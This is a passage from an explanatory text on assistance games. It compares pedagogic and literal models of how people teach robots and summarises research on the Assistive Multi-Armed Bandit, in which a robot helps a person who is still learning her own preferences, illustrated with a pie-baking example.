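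One reason is that people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't help it infer their goals.

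The paper on one-round assistance draws a different conclusion from this. It argues that a robot that expects signals responds more to what the person does, which gives her more control over the result even if the robot's model of her is wrong. The block example gives some support to both views. The literal robot is right more often with somebody who isn't signalling, but a person who wants the wide shape never gets it. With the pedagogic robot, she can always get the shape she wants once she learns how the robot reads her blocks. The literal reading is therefore safer with strangers, but a household robot that works with the same person every day has more to gain from the pedagogic reading.

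### When Alice doesn't know what she likes

So far Alice has known what she wants. If she has never tasted cherry pie, she may not know whether she would like it better than apple, so the robot gets a poor answer if it asks her. Watching her doesn't help either, because she will keep choosing what she already knows.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem as a repeated choice among options whose average rewards nobody knows at first. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot picks that option or another one, and the person sees the reward from the robot's choice. The robot sees the person's suggestions but never the rewards.

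Suppose apple pie is worth 6 to Alice, which she knows, and cherry pie is worth 8 on average, which she doesn't. Her first cherry pie is burnt and worth only 3, so she asks for apple from then on. A robot that bakes whatever she has requested most often will soon bake only apple. Chan and colleagues prove that a person and robot can get stuck like this permanently. They also prove that a different robot avoids the problem if the person most often asks for whatever has been best so far. This robot serves every option occasionally, at a decreasing rate, and otherwise follows the person's most frequent request. The person gradually learns what she likes, and the average loss per round falls to zero.

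They also trained robots by reinforcement learning to help simulated people in a task with four options and 50 rounds. In one version, the robot could choose an option itself or let the person choose. It learned to try all the options evenly, then let the person choose for a while, and finally stick with what seemed to be her favourite. In the kitchen, the robot would bake a few pies before asking which one Alice prefers. This gives a new reason to guess first, since Alice needs to taste the pies before she can give a useful answer.

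The simulated people used five learning strategies. One was to ask for the same option again if it had gone well and switch at random if it hadn't. This strategy works poorly for someone acting alone, but it lets the robot infer exactly how each round went. With a robot's help, the simulated people who used it came close to the best result that any of them achieved alone.

The robots did much worse when they wrongly assumed that people already knew what they liked. Under four of the five strategies, people got less reward than they would have with no help. The opposite mistake was usually milder. When the person did know what she liked, robots trained to help a learner still improved her results in four cases out of five, though by less than a robot with the right assumption. The exception, a robot trained with people who learned nearly optimally, left her considerably worse off. All of these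 people were simulated, and the researchers say they don't know how well the results would carry over to real people.
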